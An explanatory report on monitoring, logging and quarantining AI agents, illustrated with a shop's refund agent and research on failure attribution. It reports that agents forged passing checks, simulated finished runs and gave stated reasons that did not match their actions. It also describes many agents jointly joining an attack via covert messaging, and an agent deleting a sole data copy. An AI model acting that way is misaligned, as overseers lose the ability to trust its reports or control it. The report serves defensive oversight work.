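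The shop could stage the kettle recall by having the agent list 400 proposed refunds without paying any. A program compares each entry with the orders. The gateway then releases four refunds, another 40 after a clerk has checked the first four, and the rest after a second check. If the warehouse mistyped the batch number and the clerk notices at the first check, the error costs £160 instead of £16,000. Staging takes up the clerk's time and adds a new source of mistakes, because the facts can change between check and payment. For example, a customer on the list may have received store credit in the meantime. The industrial framework checks again whether the official version has been updated before it admits a change, and the gateway would likewise have to recheck each order just before paying.

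### Automatic stops and unfinished work

An automatic stop shortens the response time from minutes to seconds. Pathak and Jain raise their response in steps, from a simple alert to quarantine, which takes away an agent's tools and network access. The level depends on the type of violation and on how many the agent has committed recently:

level = min(4, b + ⌊v / k⌋)

Here b is the starting level for this type of violation, v is the number of recent violations, and k is the number needed to go up one level. The brackets mean rounding down, and level 4 is quarantine. With b = 1 and k = 2, an agent reaches quarantine at six violations.

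The paper adds a circuit breaker for bursts of violations. It quarantines an agent at once if the agent commits more than 3k violations within a quarter of the usual period. With k = 2, it acts on the seventh violation, one later than the gradual formula does if b is 1. The breaker may be useful mainly because it keeps the agent quarantined until a person has reviewed the case, whereas under the formula an agent's level falls again as old violations drop out of the count. In the refund example, either mechanism would quarantine the agent after six or seven wrong refunds, which take only three or four seconds, provided that a rule recognises each one as wrong.

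Stopping an agent quickly can itself cause harm. In an example from Wang and colleagues, shutting down a trading agent between two offsetting trades exposes the bank to a price risk it never chose. Their framework therefore offers four responses short of shutdown, each of which leaves a different gap in operations.

| Response in MI9 | For the refund agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
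| Closer monitoring | It continues, and a clerk sees high-risk decisions | It can make other payments in the meantime |
| No new plans | It finishes open complaints and takes no new ones | 50 open complaints can mean 50 more refunds |
| Fewer tools | It can read orders and write letters but can't pay | Its letters may promise refunds that nobody sends |
| Isolation | All its tools return simulated replies | Customers hear nothing until a clerk takes over |

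Starting with the mildest response makes sense for an agent that acts a few times an hour. But when an agent issues two refunds a second, each minute spent on a response that doesn't work lets through another 120. The shop should remove the refund tool immediately, which stops the losses and still lets the agent tell customers that their refund will take longer. If the alarm was false, the shop can restore the tool within minutes.

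Resuming stopped tasks can also cause errors. Suppose the agent is stopped after paying a customer £40 but before writing to her. She hears nothing, complains again, and a new run may pay her a second time. Wang, Liu and colleagues warn of a related error, in which an agent resumes from a saved state that no longer matches the current design. The refund agent would make this error if it resumed at two o'clock with order data from 10:21, after a clerk had settled the complaint by hand. Before any task resumes, the harness should fetch the order again and check for a completed payment. The log should list each interrupted task and its last completed step.

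### When the logging service is down

If the log store fails while the agent continues at two refunds a second, the agent will make 1,200 payments in ten minutes without a central record. The shop has to decide in advance whether to block actions it can't record (failing closed) or allow them (failing open).

Pathak and Jain base this choice on risk. Their system fails closed for the 18% of operations that handle European customers' personal data, redirects medium-risk operations and only raises an alert for low-risk ones. In their tests with an attacker forging telemetry, 1.3% of the forgeries got past a system that failed closed and 18.4% got past one that failed open, but failing closed made the service 8.2% less available.

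When the attacker suppressed telemetry instead, failing closed reduced availability by 11.5%, yet 7.7% of the omissions got through with either policy. That makes sense, because a system can block an operation over a missing record only if it detects that the record is missing.

The gateway can detect every unsaved decision if it pays each refund only after the log store confirms that it saved the decision. This adds a little time to each payment and makes refunds depend on one more service, so an attacker who can overload the log store can halt refunds.

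A local buffer lets the gateway keep logging when the log store fails briefly. The gateway writes each entry to its own disk and forwards it once the store is back. Disk space isn't a problem, since 1,200 entries of three kilobytes each take up less than four megabytes. But an intruder on the gateway could change these entries before they reach the protected log, so the shop should limit how many can wait in the buffer. It might allow 100 refunds during an outage and then refuse more until the store is back.

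Order lookups can continue during a logging failure if the shop accepts a gap in that part of the record, but lookups of other customers' data should follow the same rule as refunds. The shop must always be able to stop the agent, even when logging fails. If the harness can't withdraw the payment key without recording the withdrawal, a logging failure could leave a faulty agent running.

### Many agents at once

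If a shop runs 50 copies of its refund agent and caps each at 20 refunds a minute, together they can still issue 1,000 a minute. The shop therefore also needs a cap on the account they all pay from.

Alarms on individual agents can miss a fault that all the copies share. Suppose 50 copies each usually pay ten refunds an hour. If refunds arrive independently, each copy's count typically varies by about three, the square root of ten, so a copy that pays 12 in an hour looks normal. If all 50 pay 12, the total is 600 instead of 500. The total usually varies by only about 22, so chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in 50,000 hours. An alarm on the total would catch the change but wouldn't reveal the cause, because a batch of faulty products would also raise all the counts. Comparing refunds with complaints would help to distinguish a real rush of refund requests from a fault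 in the agents.

The figures from the Hugging Face attack follow the same pattern. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood found 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on the board. That is about 58 each, or roughly eight a day if spread evenly over the week under study. OpenAI trains its agents to talk to each other, and no one would set a threshold that low for a single agent's messages in a system where such talk is normal. It would have been easier to notice the total, or the fact that agents were writing to each other in a place meant for files.

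About 700 of those agents gradually joined the attack. A useful measure here is the number of different agents that contact the same outside system. One agent that tries an unfamiliar address may have made a mistake, but when 30 try the same one within an hour, they probably share an instruction or learned of the address from each other. Counting them requires a single log for all agents, with the destination in its own field.

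Stopping 50 agents one by one takes too long. If a clerk needs six seconds for each, the last one runs for five more minutes, and the system may start new copies in the meantime. Withdrawing the payment key they all share is faster, but it also stops the copies that work correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that when an operator restricts an agent, the agents it started may have to lose the same permissions, because it could otherwise use them to get around the restriction.

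Copies also tend to fail together because they use the same model and instructions. The shop can limit this by giving a new version to one copy first, which exposes only 2% of refunds to a new fault. But one copy handles only ten refunds an hour, so an alarm that needs 60 refunds takes six hours to go off, and the shop has to wait at least that long before it updates the other 49.

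## How well, and at what cost, can failures be found in the records?

After an alarm or a complaint, someone has to find the step where the agent went wrong. This is easy for the toaster refund because the trace has only eight spans and the order number changes from 5102 to 5120 between two of them. A coding agent can take 200 steps, most of which look reasonable, so researchers are testing whether language models can find the faulty step, a task they call failure attribution.

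### Two tests from 2025

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs, none with planted errors, from systems in which several agents answer questions together. Three experts spent nearly half an hour per run marking the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. GPT-4o then looked for both in one of three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

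Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with a score of 53.5%, while reading step by step worked best for finding the step, with 14.2%. Averaged the same way, random guessing would get 11.6% of the steps right, because many of the logs have ten steps or fewer. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, in which a model had to find every error in a trace and name its type. The researchers used 148 traces in a format based on OpenTelemetry, in which four annotators had marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on information searches and 5.0% on software repairs for identifying both the location and the type of errors. For location alone it scored 54.6% and 23.8%, so naming the type was a large part of the difficulty. The errors in the search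 traces occurred naturally, but the researchers provoked some of those in the repair traces with extra instructions, such as limits on output length. Three of the eight models couldn't process the repair traces because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

### Results from 2026

Scores have risen since then, though mostly on short logs. *FALAT* (2026), a method that follows how decisions, tool results and messages depend on one another, finds the exact step in 46.0% of the short runs collected by Zhang, Yin and colleagues and 29.1% of the long ones. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method with a different model on 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps, and the method found the exact step in only 2.8% of them.

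Their own method reached 24.1%. It summarises the log in segments, picks out suspicious steps and retrieves their original text. It then adds the instruction the acting agent received, to check whether the error was already in it. If the shop's refund agent wrongly tells the payment agent to refund order 5120, the payment agent's call looks like the mistake, but that agent only did what it was told. The method can tell these cases apart only if the log contains the instruction.

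*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models on natural failures in three kinds of work. The table shows the highest score for each kind next to the other results.

| Failed runs, all natural | Average steps | Exact step found | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team question-answering, short | 9 | 46.0% | *FALAT* |
| Team question-answering, long | 52 | 29.1% | *FALAT* |
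| Science | 10 | 63.2% | GPT-5.5, in Rahman and colleagues |
| Software repair | 28 | 26.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Rahman and colleagues |
| Work in a computer terminal | 33 | 32.3% | GPT-5.5, in Rahman and colleagues |
| Five mixed sources | 156 | 24.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |

Stronger models released since then may do better, but a larger model isn't a sure remedy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that commercial models beat much smaller open ones only modestly on long runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the large models did. When it chose among several attempts by a coding agent, the success rate on terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A shop could use such a model to choose among proposed refunds, but only before paying them.

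### How to read these scores

A score for finding errors means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple guess. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI systems doing science, 68.1% of first errors occur at the first step, so a program that always named that step would score 68.1% without reading anything. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) reports that always naming the longest step scores 19.0% on the long runs of Zhang, Yin and colleagues. That is more than twice the 8.8% that GPT-4o achieved with the best of the three reading methods.

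Human experts also disagree about which step is faulty. When two annotators of *LongRCA Bench* read the same run, they named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Two experts later settled the disagreements, so the final labels are more reliable than one person's opinion. Still, a program that scores 24.1% is closer to the performance of a single human reader than it first appears.

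Some of the disagreement is about which step to blame. Suppose the model writes 5120 instead of 5102, and a clerk who can see both numbers approves the refund. Zhang, Yin and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task, which here is the model's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the approval, because the clerk's job was to catch the error and until then the task could still succeed. The shop needs to know about both steps so that it can fix both the agent and the approval process.

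A failed run may also have no single step that marks the failure. Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of failed runs had no turning point and went wrong gradually.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the researcher knows where the error is. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. The labels are reliable, but the runs average only 7.5 steps, and the errors are limited to kinds the researchers thought of. Results on planted errors can also be far too optimistic. The detector in the order-processing experiment caught all 72 planted faults. No method in the table comes close to that on natural faults, although those methods also had the harder task of finding the exact step rather than just noticing a fault.

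### What a thinner log costs

Chen and colleagues measured how much missing parts of a log matter. They collected records of 220 natural failures, which included everything each agent had read and written, plus metadata such as the agents' settings and the system's design. They then hid parts of these records from a program that searched them for the faulty step.

| What the program could read | Exact step found |
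|---|---|
| Everything, and it could rerun the system | 33% |
| Everything | 30% |
| No metadata | 23% |
| No inputs | 19% |
| Neither | 17% |

Hiding the inputs made failures hardest to diagnose. If the log shows only that the model requested a refund on order 5120, a reader can't tell whether the model misread the complaint or the customer typed the wrong number. Chen and colleagues also estimate that, from outputs alone, developers can't reliably explain at least 21% of the failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected.

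A shop that leaves OpenTelemetry's message fields switched off records even less than the least detailed of these logs, because it stores neither the inputs nor the outputs. These scores are for a program that has the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the score for a full log drops from 30% to 26%. A shop investigating a complaint can usually supply the answer because it knows which order the customer meant, but a monitor that looks for errors before anyone complains has to work without it.

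### Most alarms for rare events are false

The results so far are for runs already known to have failed. A monitor first has to decide whether a run failed, and the large models are better at this than at finding the step where it failed. On the software repairs in Rahman and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of the failed runs, and 61% of the runs it flagged had failed.

Those figures look usable only because about half of the test runs, 306 of 600, had failed. GPT-5.5 must have flagged about 161 of the 294 correct runs, or 55%. If only 1% of a company's runs fail, then in 10,000 runs the same model would flag 82 failed ones and about 5,400 correct ones, so 1.5% of the runs it flagged would be actual failures. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct runs but missed two thirds of the failures. At the same 1% failure rate, 1.8% of the runs it flagged would be actual failures.

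A general formula shows how this depends on the rate of failures:

share of alarms that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, r is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags.

Suppose ten of a million actions are harmful. A much better monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless actions would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its 1,009 alarms would be real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless actions.

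The work of reviewing alarms depends on how many actions the agents take. At 200 complaints a day and three tool calls each, the shop's agent needs about four and a half years to take a million actions, so the monitor would raise an alarm roughly every other day. A company whose agents take a million actions a day would need more than ten people to read alarms full time, and each of them would see a real one about once every nine working hours. If they recognised real alarms only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous command, the company would stop about one of the nine harmful actions its monitor flagged.

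Five minutes is also optimistic for a long trace. The annotators in *TRAIL* needed 30 to 40 minutes for each one, and at that speed 1,009 alarms would take more than 500 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen write that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% suffer from burnout.

A second check can reduce the review work. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, 58 alarms remain, of which about 14% are real. Reviewing them takes five hours instead of 84, but the second check also discards one harmful action the first had caught. An exact rule, where one is possible, is better than either check. For example, comparing the order number in the complaint with the one in the refund almost never raises a false alarm, because it requires no judgement.

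### Counting what the monitor missed

To know that a monitor caught nine out of ten harmful actions, someone has to know about the one it missed, which the alarms don't reveal. So if a developer publishes only the number of alarms its monitor raised, readers can't tell how many harmful actions it missed.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged actions works if harm is common. If a reviewer reads 3,000 of them and finds no harm, the true rate of harm is probably below 0.1% (three divided by the sample size gives the upper limit at 95% confidence). But 0.1% of a million is 1,000 harmful actions. To show that the monitor missed no more than ten in a million, the company would need to review 300,000 actions and find no harm in any of them, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

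Planting harmful actions is much cheaper, but real ones may be harder to recognise. A company can also run two monitors and estimate the total number of harmful actions from how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If one monitor finds nine harmful actions, the other finds eight, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 6 = 12. Together the monitors found 11, so they probably missed one. The estimate assumes that the monitors fail independently, and two monitors built on the same model probably don't. They would overlook the same actions, so their lists would match closely and the company would wrongly conclude that it had missed almost nothing.

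Outside reports can also reveal failures that the monitor missed. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it, so any catch rate based on OpenAI's own alarms at that point would have left out the attack. For the shop, the outside reports are customers' complaints, and someone should check whether the monitor had raised an alarm for each justified complaint.

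### Reasoning traces as evidence

According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report recommends monitoring agents' reasoning traces for unsafe plans before the agents act. A reasoning trace can also explain why an agent took an action. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a weeks-long experiment. From the log of actions alone, the deletion could be sabotage or a typing error. The agent's text shows that it wanted to free space, so a developer knows to give the agent more space and to block the deletion of files without a backup.

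But someone checking the trace for bad intentions would have found nothing, because the agent had none. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, some in runs that passed their final test. In 97% of the 65 actions, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. Agents also seldom write that they have made a mistake. When there was no error message, they noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

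These figures come from an unfinished preprint, and its authors present the findings on self-detection as preliminary. They also call their estimate of how often agents fail to notice a mistake a lower bound, because they could judge only the reasoning they could see. But this limitation seems to make the estimate an upper bound, since an agent might notice a mistake without writing it down.

An agent's written reasoning may not match its actions. In an example from *TRAIL*, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. A monitor that read the reasoning would have recorded a search that never took place. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that forged a passing check or simulated a finished run. The shop should therefore check a statement like "I have verified the order number" against the order system's own record.

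An agent's stated reason can also be wrong even when its action matches it. Rahman and colleagues note that developers train agents for long tasks largely by rewarding the final outcome. That reward doesn't depend on whether the written reasons were the real ones, so a model can learn to produce a plausible justification along with a successful result.

Suppose a customer threatens to post a bad review, and the agent refunds her and explains that the policy covers damaged goods. The shop can test this explanation by running the same complaint 100 times with the threat and 100 times without it, using stored tool results. If the agent proposes a refund 80 times with the threat and 30 times without, the threat has a large influence, even if no reasoning trace mentions it. The test can't show whether the threat caused the original refund, because the agent sometimes proposes one without a threat.

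A suspicious reasoning trace is a good reason to hold a payment and look closer, but a trace that looks innocent is weak evidence that the payment is right.

### Storing is cheap, reading isn't

Suppose the refund agent's first model call contains 3,000 tokens of instructions, policy, tool descriptions and complaint, and each later call adds 500. The four calls then contain 15,000 input tokens in total, and the model writes perhaps 800 more. For a coding agent, a realistic trace size is 617,000 tokens, based on the software repairs in *TRAIL*. The other assumptions are 200 tasks a day, four bytes per token, £0.02 a month to store a gigabyte, and £1 for a model to read a million tokens.

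| | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 63 kilobytes | 2.5 megabytes |
| One year of traces | 4.6 gigabytes | 180 gigabytes |
| Storing that year's traces | 9p a month | £3.60 a month |
| Having a model read every trace once | £3 a day | £123 a day |

These prices are illustrative. A monitoring vendor may charge 100 times as much for searchable storage, but even then the refund agent's traces would cost only £9 a month. Much of the data is repeated, because each model call includes the whole conversation so far. If the shop stores each piece of text once and records which calls contained it, the refund traces shrink by about 70%.

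On these assumptions, reading one coding trace costs about 1,000 times as much as storing it for a year, so most of the logging costs that worry Srikumar and Nguyen would come from processing the traces. The cost of reading also depends on the method. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' test on long runs, GPT-4o used about 17,000 tokens per log when it read the whole log at once and 88,000 when it went step by step. A combination of the two methods used 149,000 and found the exact faulty step in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone.

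Running a light check on every request, and a thorough one only on those it flags, avoids most of the thorough reading. The classifiers described earlier went from adding 23% to the compute Anthropic's models use to adding about 1%. If the thorough check still uses as much compute per request as before, it can run on at most one request in 23, and on fewer because the light check also uses some of that 1%. For the coding agent, sending one trace in 23 to the expensive reader would cut the daily bill from £123 to about £5, plus the cost of the light check.

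A first stage that takes little compute can miss many unsafe actions. In Rahman and colleagues' audit, a simple search for text patterns missed 77% of them, so as a first stage it would have passed at most 23% to the thorough check. The search's true miss rate may be even higher. The audit used a keyword scan, presumably a broader one, to find candidates, so the 65 unsafe actions don't include any that lacked those keywords.

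Methods that need little computing don't have to be that crude. The zero-replay study trained a small statistical model on structural features of traces, without using a language model. The model takes a few seconds to train on an ordinary processor and finds the decisive step in 36.5% of the short runs and 24.1% of the long ones from Zhang, Yin and colleagues' collection. These results don't show that it would work as a first stage, because it was trained on other runs from the same collection and all the runs had failed.

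### What to sample and what to keep

The other way to save money is to keep only some of the traces. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers do this with internet traffic, for instance by logging one data packet in 1,000. An agent's spans are useful only together, so the decision to keep or discard has to apply to the whole trace. If each of the eight spans in a refund at the shop had an independent 10% chance of being kept, only one trace in 100 million would be complete. The software can avoid this by calculating the decision from the trace's identifier, which gives the same result in every component.

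A random sample is enough to estimate an error rate. A 10% sample of 6,000 monthly refunds contains 600. If 1% of them are wrong, the manager can estimate the error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 3%, but not a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%.

The same sample has a 90% chance of missing a given refund that a customer later disputes, and it is also poor at catching rare harm. If ten actions in a million are harmful and a company keeps a random 1%, it has less than a 10% chance of keeping any of the ten.

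The software can hold the whole trace until the task ends and keep it if something looks wrong, instead of choosing at random when the task begins. Engineers call this tail sampling. The shop might keep every trace with an error, a blocked proposal, an alarm or a refund over £50, plus 5% of the others. Error rates calculated from these traces would be too high unless the shop corrected for the selection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks raised an alarm. The shop keeps those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so 29% of the stored traces contain an alarm, but only 2% of tasks raised one. Counting each randomly kept trace 20 times corrects this.

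Tail sampling depends on recognising a problem before the software deletes the trace. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software and terminal work ended on a step that looked correct. The toaster refund would also have looked correct, so the shop would probably have deleted its trace weeks before the customer wrote again.

For an audit, the shop therefore has to keep a short record of every refund, including the ones that looked fine. At three kilobytes each, 200 records a day come to about 220 megabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. The shop can keep the full traces for 30 days, the period suggested earlier for reasoning traces and drafts. This gives most customers time to complain. After that, it can keep the complete traces of cases that are still open, plus a random sample of the rest for its statistics, with personal details removed.
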